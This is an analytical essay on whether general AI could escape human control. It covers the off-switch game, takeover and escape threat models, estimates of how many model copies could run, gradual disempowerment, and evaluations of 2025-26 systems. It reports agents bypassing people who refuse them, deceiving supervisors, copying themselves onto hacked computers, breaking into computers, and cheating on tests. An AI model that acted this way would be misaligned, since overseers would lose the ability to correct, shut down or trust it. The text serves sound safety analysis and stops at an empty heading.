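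These replies weaken the theorems as forecasts, but LeCun's argument from evolution still fails, because the example of the two doors shows that a machine without a drive to dominate can have a reason to avoid shutdown. The likelihood of trouble depends on what the machine's goals are, how far into the future they reach, and how easily it could get what it lacks. LeCun's coffee robot soon achieves its small goal, while a machine with the goal of keeping a company profitable for as long as possible would never finish.

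### Would goals appear anyway?

If goals are what make general intelligence dangerous, people could try to build general systems without them, as Bengio has proposed. Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect systems with goals anyway: they are useful, they may be the cheapest to build, and they may appear by accident.

Carlsmith puts most weight on usefulness. Running a business or a scientific programme means choosing actions for their results, in situations that no one has fully described in advance. Customers also tend to want the result itself. He quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who points out that people want to be at their destination without driving, rather than get good advice from a map about which route to drive.

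A group of narrower systems could do some of this work. For example, three programs might together replace a chief executive. One would propose plans, another would predict their profits, and a third would predict whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical. None of the three would have the goal of making the company rich, but together they would behave like a planner that did. People could take over some of the steps and use them as checks, but Carlsmith expects that competition would make companies reluctant to keep slow humans in the process.

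Training could also produce goals that nobody asked for. Suppose a developer trains an AI on day-long jobs, such as repairing a large program, and rewards it only for the finished result. Training strengthens whatever the system did in its successful attempts. Those attempts often involved getting past an obstacle, such as a missing file or a refused permission, so the system may learn to get past obstacles in general. That could include getting past a person who says no, unless the developer takes care to penalise such behaviour. Developers would also struggle to keep the system from learning about its own situation, because its training text describes computers, companies and off switches at length.

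Training can also discourage power-seeking. Carlsmith thinks developers would presumably penalise any power-seeking they could see, and that a system might learn never to consider such plans. He would regard that as great news, but calls it "a delicate dance", because the system would have to plan well towards a flawed objective, understand that power would help, and consistently ignore that fact.

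Carlsmith is also cautious about the argument from usefulness. People have often predicted that a machine would need a certain ability to do a task because humans use that ability, and he thinks such predictions have quite a poor record. Driverless cars, for example, drive without much understanding of the world beyond the road.

Grace accepts that companies will want systems with some kind of goals, but she doubts those goals will be the dangerous kind. The classic argument is about an agent that ranks every possible state of the world and always picks the action that leads to the best one. Grace points out that much useful behaviour is only loosely goal-directed. A system might have a large set of habits that usually produce good results, or pursue an objective in one setting and drop it in another. People behave this way too, as when a receptionist tries to keep callers happy but doesn't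 look for ways to take over the telephone network.

Her distinction makes the commercial argument less alarming, because a company that needs a receptionist has no reason to pay for a world-ranking planner. How much less alarming depends on how long and varied the jobs become. Habits are enough for answering the telephone, but a system that had to run a drug company for ten years would meet many situations for which it had no habit, and would have to work out which actions would lead to the result its owners wanted. General intelligence without goals would therefore be possible, but its most profitable uses seem to call for at least some goals.

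### The off-switch game

Russell proposes giving machines a goal that includes a reason to accept correction. The machine would pursue what people want while remaining unsure what that is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, shows when this would succeed.

In the game, a robot is considering an action that may help or harm a human. It can act at once and bypass her off switch, propose the action and let her decide, or switch itself off. Its only goal is to do what is best for her. If she always judges correctly, proposing the action is never worse than the alternatives, because she will block it only if it would harm her, and in that case blocking it also serves the robot's goal.

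Real humans make mistakes. Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability p and −10 otherwise, and she misjudges it with probability e. The robot's three choices then have these average values:

Acting: 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

Deferring: 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10p − 10e

Switching itself off: 0

Deferring is better than acting when 10p − 10e is greater than 20p − 10, which simplifies to e < 1 − p. Since 1 − p is how often the robot would be wrong if it acted on its own, the robot defers when the human would make fewer mistakes than it would. For deferring to also be better than switching off, e must be less than p, but that condition matters only when the action is more likely to be bad than good.

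| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring if the human is never wrong | If she is wrong 5% of the time | If she is wrong 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 | 3 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 9 | 6.5 |

When the robot is 60% confident, it does better by deferring to a human whose error rate is below 40%. When it is 95% confident, her error rate must be below 5%. A human who is wrong 30% of the time would therefore lose control as the robot's confidence rose from 60% to 95%, even though she was as competent as before.

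Sometimes a machine should not let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car is better than the toddler at choosing what to do, so nobody would want it to give the child an off switch. But the same reasoning would apply to adults if machines became much better than people at judging what is good for people.

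The 5% limit applies only when the possible gain and loss are the same size. If the possible loss were 100 rather than 10, a robot with 95% confidence would defer to a human who was wrong about a third of the time, because her veto would sometimes prevent a large loss. A machine that gave heavy weight to rare disasters would therefore have more reason to keep its off switch than the table suggests.

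Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a formula for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve:

Δ = σ²R − |μ|C

Here Δ is how much better deferring is than the robot's next best choice. The robot expects the action to be worth μ, and the variance σ² measures how unsure it is of that value. R is how strongly the human's chance of permitting an action rises with the action's value, and C is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The case for deferring gets stronger as the robot becomes less certain and weaker as the human becomes more erratic.

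The paper shows that making every robot very unsure of what people want would make robots less useful. A robot that is less certain than its evidence warrants keeps asking about things it could have handled, or fails to find the useful action at all, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. But later work still finds that robots need some uncertainty. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a human who signals her preferences to a robot that learns from them. It finds that if she can make mistakes, the robot will keep its off switch only if it remains uncertain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise found that a robot that knows a human is irrational has less reason to let her switch it off if it is too sure of what she wants.

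### When the machine knows things the human doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that a robot may bypass even a perfectly rational human whose goals it shares.

In their example, someone wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs either an old or a new operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained some code that works on only one of the two systems, again with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code would have these values:

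| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks, she can't tell which code it has. Giving permission would be worth −1 on average on the old system, so she refuses there, but +2 on the new system, so she agrees. Always asking is therefore worth 1 on average across all four cases.

The pair can do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. Running old code is worth +3 or −1, so at worst it does little harm. She can still refuse new code on the old system, where it would crash her computer. The assistant bypasses her half the time for her own benefit, since this plan is worth 7/4 on average, more than any other.

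Garber and colleagues prove that if the human knows everything the AI knows, the AI can always defer without any loss. If the AI knows everything the human knows, it never needs to defer. Between those extremes, giving the human more information, or the AI less, sometimes makes the AI defer less often. Letting the two exchange a limited number of messages can have the same effect. A developer who tried to strengthen human control by keeping people better informed could therefore give the machine less reason to consult them, although the outcome would never be worse by the people's own standards.

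All of this assumes that the machine wants what the human wants. A machine that is certain of a mistaken goal gains nothing from her opinion. The basic game also has only one human, one decision and no penalty for asking her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that, in the game, the robot can learn about her wishes only from her decision. If it had another source, it might disable the switch first, learn what it needed, and then decide whether to act. Present-day AI systems also acquire their behaviour through training, and nobody can yet build in a precise degree of uncertainty about human wishes.

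Another problem with the game as a model of control is that the human keeps her off switch only while the machine calculates that her judgement is useful. Someone with lasting control of the machine could switch it off even when it was right and she was wrong.

### Would a machine fear its own successor?

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans considers a machine whose goal conflicts with human interests from the start. He uses Bostrom's example of a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which takes all the world's resources to do so. Gans argues that such a machine might hold back, because it would have the same problem controlling a more powerful machine that people have controlling it.

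He says that anyone who switches on an AI has a control problem if three conditions hold: the AI's interests differ from theirs, it wants more resources than they and everyone weaker have, and it is more powerful than they are. He models the world as a "jungle", an economy in which the strong take whatever they like from the weak. In the off-switch game, the robot wants what the human wants, so the first condition fails. With the paperclip machine, all three could hold.

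At first, though, the paperclip machine can make paperclips but has no special ability to seize anything. Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. That specialist would soon be stronger than the paperclip machine and would take its metal, along with everyone else's, to gain still more power. A superintelligent paperclip machine would foresee this and leave the specialist switched off. It would still use research AIs, since they could not take anything from it, and it would get its metal through trade.

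Gans considers whether the machine could give the specialist a safer goal, such as handing over everything it seized. He thinks the specialist would never be sure it had finished, so it would have a reason to stay on and gather more power in case its maker needed it. People face the same problem when they try to give an AI a limited goal. This is a reason to doubt LeCun's confidence about the coffee robot, because a machine that can't be certain it succeeded may treat even a small task as unfinished.

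The result depends heavily on the assumption that self-improvement creates a separate agent with its own goal. Gans admits that the danger would return if a machine could become more capable while keeping its original goal, and he says his paper can't settle whether that is possible. A machine may be able to avoid creating a rival even more easily by copying itself. A paperclip machine that ran a thousand copies of itself on more computers would gain power without creating a successor with different interests, provided each copy's goal was to increase the total number of paperclips and not just its own.

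Even a machine that couldn't do this might not hold back. People already face the problem Gans describes, but companies and governments still race to build more capable systems because they fear a rival will do it first. Two competing machines could be in the same position, but Gans's model contains only one paperclip machine and no rival.

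## Could a more intelligent machine take control while people hold the resources?

Suppose a company builds a general system whose goals conflict with people's and which would take control if it could. At the start, people hold the property, courts, armies and power stations, while the system has its intelligence and whatever access its owners have given it.

In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo gives an example in which superior knowledge would probably not be enough to take control. Modern science makes people today far more capable than people in the Stone Age, but he very much doubts that one modern person, sent back with only the knowledge in their head, could take over the Stone Age world. That person could be in only one place at a time, could not travel or send messages quickly, might die in an accident, and would have almost no infrastructure to use.

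An AI system would have fewer of these problems. It can run on many computers at once, so losing one need not stop it. Many factories, banks and networks already exist, but the system would face the difficulty that they belong to others.

Ngo sees general reasons why machines might take control and why they might not. Greater intelligence would help machines coordinate and invent technology, as it helped humans. But taking over the world is very hard, and powerful people usually act when they see their position slipping. He thinks the outcome depends on how fast AI develops, how well people can see what a system is thinking, how tightly they restrict its use, and how well they coordinate with one another.

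### Ngo's four factors

The speed of AI progress determines how long people have to react. Ngo notes that several game-playing systems, including AlphaGo, improved slowly for a long time and then went rapidly from strong amateur to superhuman play. AI research might speed up in a similar way once AI systems do most of it.

Whether a self-improving system's gains grow or shrink depends on how much each improvement adds to the next. Suppose a system is better than its predecessor by an amount δ and can design a successor that is better than itself by r × δ. Nobody knows what r would be, but if it stays constant, the gains are δ, rδ, r²δ and so on. If r is 1.2, the tenth gain is about five times the first. If r is 0.8, the gains shrink and their total never exceeds 5δ.

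Ngo expects progress to become much faster eventually, but perhaps only after systems are already superintelligent. He gives three reasons to doubt a sudden jump: many competing researchers would already have found the easy gains, computing power grows fairly steadily, and most technologies have improved without leaps. Grace adds that feedback can be slow, since people have long used technology to improve technology.

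If people could read a system's plans, they could shut it down before it carried out a dangerous one. Developers have an advantage over brain scientists because they can read every number inside a neural network and change any of them to see what happens. They can also compare versions. If systems slightly less intelligent than people keep trying to deceive their supervisors, that is a clear warning about later ones. But a system that understands it could betray its supervisors may also understand that it would fail for now. In that case, Ngo points out, the first system to show any sign of betrayal might be one that expected to succeed.

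A company could also put its AI in the Stone Age visitor's position by running it on secure computers and allowing it only actions approved in advance, such as answering questions. Ngo thinks this would be much safer but doubts that such an AI could compete in a market where customers want an assistant that can do things for them.

Such restrictions would last longer if companies and governments agreed on them. Ngo is not optimistic, because countries have failed to coordinate adequately on global warming even though it is well documented and gets worse gradually. He thinks agreement would be easier if AI took decades to pass human level, or if weaker systems misbehaved in ways that would plainly be catastrophic in stronger ones. A reader of his essay objected that humans would not be united, and that people would recruit AI systems against each other and remove restrictions to gain an advantage.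 There is a precedent in the Tlaxcalans, who joined Cortés against the Aztecs.

### Can a head start last?

Grace imagines a contest between Charlotte, who is more intelligent, and David, who has more of everything else. The argument that AI will take over assumes that Charlotte's share of control will grow anyway. Grace knows of no theoretical reason to expect this. David's share might grow instead, because people with money and allies can use them to get more.

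Even an enormous lead in resources is temporary if the other side keeps growing faster. Suppose David begins with 10,000 times Charlotte's resources and his grow by 3% a year. If hers grow by 30% a year, she catches up in about 40 years. If hers double every year, it takes about 14. But David can intervene by taxing Charlotte, refusing to trade with her or taking what she has, all of which are easiest while she is still weak.

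Greater intelligence also helps only where there is room to do better, which Grace calls headroom. No machine can beat a careful person at noughts and crosses, and no designer can make a fork twice as good as existing ones. The weather is chaotic, so even a superintelligence might not predict it much further ahead than people can. If human behaviour is similarly hard to predict, complicated schemes that depend on it will tend to fail. A plan with 20 steps, each with a 90% chance of working, succeeds only 12% of the time. If each step has a 99% chance, the plan succeeds 82% of the time, but an intelligent planner can reach 99% only if the world is that predictable. A good planner would adapt when a step failed, so a flexible plan with 90% steps would succeed more than 12% of the time.

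Grace guesses that there is a lot of room to outperform people overall, especially in contests, where being slightly better than the opponent can be enough. But she points out that the machine's opponents would be people with the latest AI tools of the time. Image-generating programs, for example, let an artist in late 2022 make pictures far faster than one in 2015. If people keep getting tools nearly as capable as the hostile system, its lead over them may stay small. This works only if the tools do what people want, which can't be taken for granted if they come from the same developers and the same kind of training as the hostile system.

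### Chess without a queen

Chess gives a way to measure how much skill can make up for missing resources. Volunteers have adapted versions of Leela Chess Zero, a free chess engine, to start games without some of their pieces. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) describes 31 games that the engine played without a rook, which players have traditionally considered a hopeless handicap between good players. Its 17 opponents had international ratings from 1900 (a strong club player) to 2463 (an international master). They each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, and they played for prize money. Leela moved within seconds and won most of the games.

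*Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, a post by Larry Kaufman, reports three faster matches between Leela and the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura. Kaufman is also a grandmaster and helps run the project. The table also includes Leela's games against other leading players.

| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Time per player | Result for Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | 17 players rated 1900 to 2463 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
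| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Won 9.5 to 4.5 |
| Knight | Nakamura | A few minutes | Won 14 to 2 |
| Queen | Nakamura | About a minute | Drawn match |

Having more time helped the players greatly. To expect an even score against Leela without a rook, a player would have needed a rating of about 2900 in the fast games, higher than nearly any human's, but only about 2300 to 2400 in the slow ones. Even with plenty of time, players had to be very accurate. Nobody won a rook-odds game in Jerusalem with an accuracy score below 97%, and some lost with scores above 90%. Leela kept positions complicated until its opponent overlooked something.

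In 2026 the Leela chess project offered $300 to the first strong titled player to beat its engine over 30 fast games in which Leela gave up its queen and the human gave up only a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best fast players, won by 20 to 14. He lost more games than he won on his first day, and said that his earlier practice against Leela without its queen had helped.

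These results suggest that a large material advantage doesn't always settle a contest, though a large enough one still does. A reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess beat Leela, after about nine attempts, when it started without its bishops and knights. The reader kept exchanging pieces until Leela had so few possible moves that the reader could check each one. Ngo's restricted deployment relies on the same idea, that a system with few possible actions is easier to supervise.

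Leela's results also depend on its skill at exploiting human mistakes. An ordinary engine chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will find the best reply, so it has little reason to set traps when it starts a rook down. Leela's developers trained the handicap versions against programs that imitate human players, so those versions learned which positions people misplay. The public results probably overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people tend to stop playing once they win consistently, and that they copy Leela's fast pace and so play worse than usual.

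Chess leaves out most of the advantages people would have in a struggle for control. Both players see the whole board, and neither can change the rules, call for help or unplug the other. Leela could also learn from a huge number of lost games, because it could keep playing after each loss. A system that tried to seize power and failed might not get another attempt, while its supervisors could rehearse against weaker systems, as Xiong did. But the material in chess is fixed, whereas a machine in the world could gain resources by earning money or finding allies.

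### What copying changes

Unlike the visitor to the Stone Age, an AI system need not be alone. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy, so a company that has just finished training one has the hardware to run a great many copies.

Suppose the hardware performed 5 × 10²⁶ operations during three months of training. Three months is about 7.8 million seconds, so the hardware can perform

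5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 6.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

A language model writes in tokens, which are short words or parts of longer ones. Each token takes about two operations for every parameter, or adjustable number, that the model uses to produce it. Companies rarely publish that number for their best models, but if it is a trillion, each token takes 2 × 10¹² operations. The hardware can then produce

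6.4 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 32 million tokens a second

At ten tokens a second, about three times the speed of speech, this is roughly 3.2 million streams of text at once. Each could run nonstop, for about four times as many hours a week as an employee works. If each stream did as much useful work per hour as a person, which is a large assumption, together they would equal about 13 million full-time workers, or about 8% of the American workforce.

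Real figures would be lower. Chips can process long stretches of text at once during training, but a model has to write its answers one token at a time, so the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Each stream also needs memory to store information about the text so far, and long documents take extra operations that the calculation leaves out. Part of the hardware would be serving customers or training the next model. Each task would also take time, since a problem that needs 100,000 tokens of reasoning would occupy a stream for nearly three hours.

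Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives a similar estimate in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects that the hardware used to train a powerful AI could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. But the same hardware can run fewer copies if each one runs faster. At 100 tokens a second, the 3.2 million streams become 320,000.

Copying matters because, as Grace argues, the danger depends on how much thinking the AI systems do in total. One system slightly better than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. A few million streams are much nearer the lower end of that range, but they could outnumber the staff of any research laboratory or army headquarters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly argues that merely automating present human abilities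 at much greater scale and speed could achieve things that people can't.

The millions of copies still need their owner's hardware. Ngo suggests that a superintelligence with internet access could make thousands of copies by buying or hacking computers. A trillion parameters take up about a terabyte even at one byte each, and a leading AI chip holds a few hundred gigabytes. Each separate installation would therefore need several expensive chips, which are mostly in data centres whose owners monitor their electricity costs. A small group of escaped copies could hide more easily than a large one, but it could also do less of the thinking needed to take control.

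### Taking control by force

Most accounts of how people would lose control take one of two forms. In one, which Bostrom and the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky describe, a single system makes a technological breakthrough and uses it to seize power. Suggested breakthroughs include advanced biotechnology, machines built atom by atom, and superhuman hacking. Ngo thinks some future technology would very likely give its sole possessor a decisive advantage. He thinks whether such a seizure is plausible depends mainly on whether AI develops fast enough for one system to get that far ahead.

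The system would also have to turn an idea into something physical before anyone stopped it. Building a weapon takes a laboratory and materials. Machines also still need people to keep the power on, so a takeover that destroyed the economy could destroy the machine as well. Hacking avoids some of this, because the computers already exist. But a system that shut down a country's banks would still not be governing the country, and everyone would know they had an enemy.

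Rivalry between governments could make it harder or easier for a machine to take control. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that a government would see a rival close to such power as a threat to its existence, and might attack data centres or chip factories to stop it. An AI seeking control on its own would face the same hostility. But Aguirre also expects the fear of losing to make each side develop AI faster and less carefully, so governments might build a dangerous system while trying to protect themselves from one another.

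### Losing control without a takeover

The other way people could lose control doesn't require a hostile machine. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose the ability to decide their own future because institutions no longer need them.

Economies and governments currently serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. People influence these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also simply because the institutions need them. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60% of national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. A company has to attract workers and customers, and a government that relies on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content.

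Suppose AI systems do most jobs better and more cheaply than people. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision loses business to one that doesn't. Students stop training for work they expect machines to take over. Workers can still strike, but their employers don't need them back. A government that relies on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, and those companies have more money to spend on persuading both officials and voters. All this could happen even if every machine does exactly what its owner asks.

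Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between losing influence and becoming poor. Suppose the share of the economy paid as wages falls from 60% to 6% while the economy grows tenfold. Total wages stay the same, and many people might feel no worse off. But most production would now serve somebody or something other than workers. And if AI companies bid up the price of land and energy tenfold, the same wages would no longer pay for a home and heating.

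Countries that live on oil give some idea of how this might work. Many of their governments need little from their citizens and give them little say. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can outlast the need for people's labour, at least for several decades. Norway still depends on its people, however, for nearly everything except the oil money.

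In *Why do we need social singularity*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that theories like this one leave out resistance, because they include feedback that makes matters worse but none that would slow the process. People act on what they expect, as when customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a sudden social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before such AI exists.

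This is a good objection to the idea of a smooth decline that nobody notices, but it doesn't show that people would win the conflict. English textile workers smashed machines between 1811 and 1816, and the government sent troops and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Later generations of workers won votes and higher pay partly because factories could not run without them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI would remove that leverage, so people would have their best chance of resisting while employers still needed them.

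AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* raises the objection that people already own software that is far better than they are at many things and makes many decisions for them, and this doesn't seem to have disempowered them. This is reassuring about delegation in general, but each program has taken over only part of what people do, so the example can't show what would happen if people had no work left to sell.

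### Could people and machines both gain?

Losing some control need not be a catastrophe. Grace doubts that one side's gain in power is always the other's loss. She imagines superintelligent systems that try to increase Amazon's market share within the law. In this scenario, people buy huge amounts from Amazon and wonder whether it is too much, but killing everyone is never the best way to increase sales.

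A machine whose goals conflict with people's might also prefer trading with them to trying to take control. Suppose trading would get it 60% of what it wants, while a takeover attempt would get it everything if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. Trading is then the better choice as long as the attempt's chance of success is below 60%. If people offered terms that gave the machine 90%, an attempt would make sense only if its chance of success were above 90%. Owners and governments could therefore protect themselves by making a takeover less likely to succeed or by offering the machine more for cooperating.

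Trade would not keep people safe indefinitely, because the machine would stop trading once its chance of taking control was high enough. People would be safe only while they could still defeat it, or while it cared about them for some other reason. Aguirre says a world of powerful machines outside human control "wouldn't be our world", though he accepts that it might turn out to be a good place for people to live.

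### Does capability become power?

In *Control Inversion* (2025), Aguirre argues that superintelligent systems would absorb power instead of granting it to the people who built them. By his definition, people have meaningful control of a system only if they can understand it, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He considers this essentially unattainable with a superintelligence, partly because people would be trying to control an opponent that is faster and better at strategy than they are.

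Aguirre compares the human in charge to a chief executive who is much slower than her company. At 100 times human speed, the top of Amodei's range, the staff would do 800 hours of work during her eight hours of sleep, or about five months of office work. By morning her instructions would be out of date, and she would have time to read only a small part of what had happened. Jack Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, describes Aguirre's paper as touching on some of the hardest parts of AI safety. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies trying to build such systems.

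Slow overseers can still keep control. Shareholders meet once a year and know little about their company's daily work, but they can replace its directors. They rely on auditors, courts and rules made in advance, like the automatic trading pause in Chicago. These safeguards fail if the staff can deceive the auditors or rewrite the rules, so Aguirre's comparison is most worrying when the machine is hostile as well as fast.

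The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that intelligence alone does not give a machine power. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without being like a separate species. They argue that human power has come from tools, not raw intelligence, and that people can improve an AI's abilities without giving it more power. For example, a brilliant model with no bank account and no permission to send messages can do little until someone gives it access to other systems.

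They also list ways to control AI that don't require perfect goals, such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving each program only the access its task needs. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to them, notes that they expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of human work. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates their main idea that a long chain of events separates an increase in ability from any effect on society, because benefits and risks arrive only when people use AI.

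Critics doubt that people will use this chance to hold back. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* says that profit and the race between the United States and China would remove obstacles. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, describes an interview in which Narayanan predicted that chief executives would hand most or all of their big decisions to AI systems. An executive who approves advice she can't evaluate keeps her title and legal authority, but the system is making the decisions. Aguirre expects the same and asks when the human role will shrink to clicking "yes, go ahead".

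The two sides disagree partly because they have different machines in mind. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, and their safeguards are meant for systems that people can still test and confine. Aguirre assumes that a superintelligence exists and asks who would win. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that ability becomes power only through access, and that people at first decide whether to grant it. Aguirre has the better argument about what happens next, because a company that has dismissed the people who knew how to run it can't easily take back the machine's access.

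### Is control impossible in principle?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes a broader claim than Aguirre's. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he argues that people can't fully control advanced AI and can at best make it safer, but never completely safe. He notes that nobody has proved the control problem solvable, although computer scientists normally check whether a problem has a solution before spending years looking for one.

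Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues gave a mathematical version in 2021, based on a result that Turing proved in 1936. Turing showed that no program can examine every possible program and always tell correctly whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. The argument about AI goes as follows:

1. Suppose a perfect checker could tell, for any program, whether running it would ever harm people.
2. Take any harmless program Q, and write a new program that runs Q and then does something harmful.
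3. The new program causes harm only if Q stops, so the checker's answer would reveal whether Q stops.
4. The checker could therefore solve Turing's problem for every such Q, which is impossible, so no perfect checker exists.

The proof is sound, but it only rules out a checker that is right about every possible program. People may still be able to establish whether a particular program is safe. For the same reason, engineers can't write a perfect detector of programs that freeze, but they can prove that certain programs in aircraft never will. Yampolskiy himself says that a simple program for noughts and crosses is fully controllable. The proof also doesn't depend on how intelligent Q is, so it can't show that control gets harder as machines become more capable.

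A checker could avoid the problem if it were allowed to answer "don't know" and people ran only the programs it approved. It would reject some safe programs, but it would never have to approve a dangerous one. Control also doesn't require perfect prediction, since people control chess engines without being able to predict every move.

Besides using this kind of proof, Yampolskiy concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and holds that partial safety is worthless when human survival is at stake. That standard is too strict to guide decisions. People have lived with nuclear weapons for about 80 years without any guarantee against accidental war, and measures that make such a war less likely are still worth having.

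Yudkowsky, whom Yampolskiy quotes, points out that "impossible" can mean that someone has a proof, or only that they can't see how to do it. He adds that a single counterexample would refute a claim about every possible mind, and that some human minds are kind. Most claims that controlling a superintelligence is impossible use the word in the second sense, so they could turn out to be wrong. But nobody can yet prove that a large language model is safe, so a checker that applied the strict rule about approved programs today would reject every such model.

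## What do the general AI systems of 2025 and 2026 show about human control?

Companies run large language models without proof that the models are safe. Increasingly, they run them as agents that work through long tasks without asking for approval at each step. In the summer of 2026, some of these agents broke into computers they had no permission to enter. These incidents are unusually direct evidence of how well people control machines with broad abilities. How far that evidence applies to AGI depends on how close the systems were to it.

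### How general current systems are

The ten-ability test by Hendrycks and colleagues gives each ability up to 10 points. The totals of 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5 conceal a very uneven profile:

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
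| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

Between the two models, the mathematics score rose to full marks and the reasoning score rose from 0 to 7, while the scores for speed and both kinds of long-term memory did not change. OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5, so the uneven pattern of scores probably describes current systems better than the total does.

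Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the test's equal weights because a model that stores no new memories loses only 10 points. He doubts that a system is generally intelligent if it can't retain what it learns between sessions. He notes that models compensate by keeping a lot of text in their context window or looking up information elsewhere. These workarounds may be enough for control, because one agent can continue a plan that another wrote down. Aguilera Briones points out that the test also omits autonomous agency.

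ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, comes closer to testing whether a system can learn something new. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it in September 2026 using supporting software that rival companies can't use, and 62.7% using the neutral software that the test's organisers give everyone. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on Astra as the arrival of AGI. The organisers disagreed that a high score proves AGI has arrived, because their puzzles, unlike the real world, are closed and predictable.

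METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, instead tests models on a large set of tasks that people have also done, and finds the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a "time horizon" of eight hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours. The model doesn't necessarily work for eight hours itself, and it couldn't replace an employee for a day, because few employers would accept failure half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months for the original series, which amounts to eightfold growth in a year.

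The measure has become harder to use as models have improved. When METR (2026) tried it on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the testers counted attempts to cheat. They defined cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task ruled out, and they detected it more often in Sol than in any public model they had run with the same software.

The original tasks also mostly had answers that a program could check. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America. Models had to design new evaluations, for example, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

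General AI systems also do poorly on long professional jobs. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models in eleven fields, including chip design, finance and law, and the best scored 12%. *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (Tamindir, 2026), a Turkish account of the test, adds that every model scored zero in law and that safety filters lowered some results in other fields. In 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials, the models broke at least one rule they had been given.

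Such results go out of date quickly. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks after that test came out. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI claims that Astra passed a different legal test more than twice as often as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI also said that Astra answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts, which means it failed at least once on the other 37.5%.

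Today's systems are general in the sense that one model can attempt work in almost any field, but they are unreliable at long jobs and at judgements no program can check. This is only partly reassuring, because a system doesn't need to be good at everything to escape supervision. Breaking into computers could help it escape, and that task has a clear test of success, which is the kind of task where models have improved fastest.

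### The attack on Hugging Face

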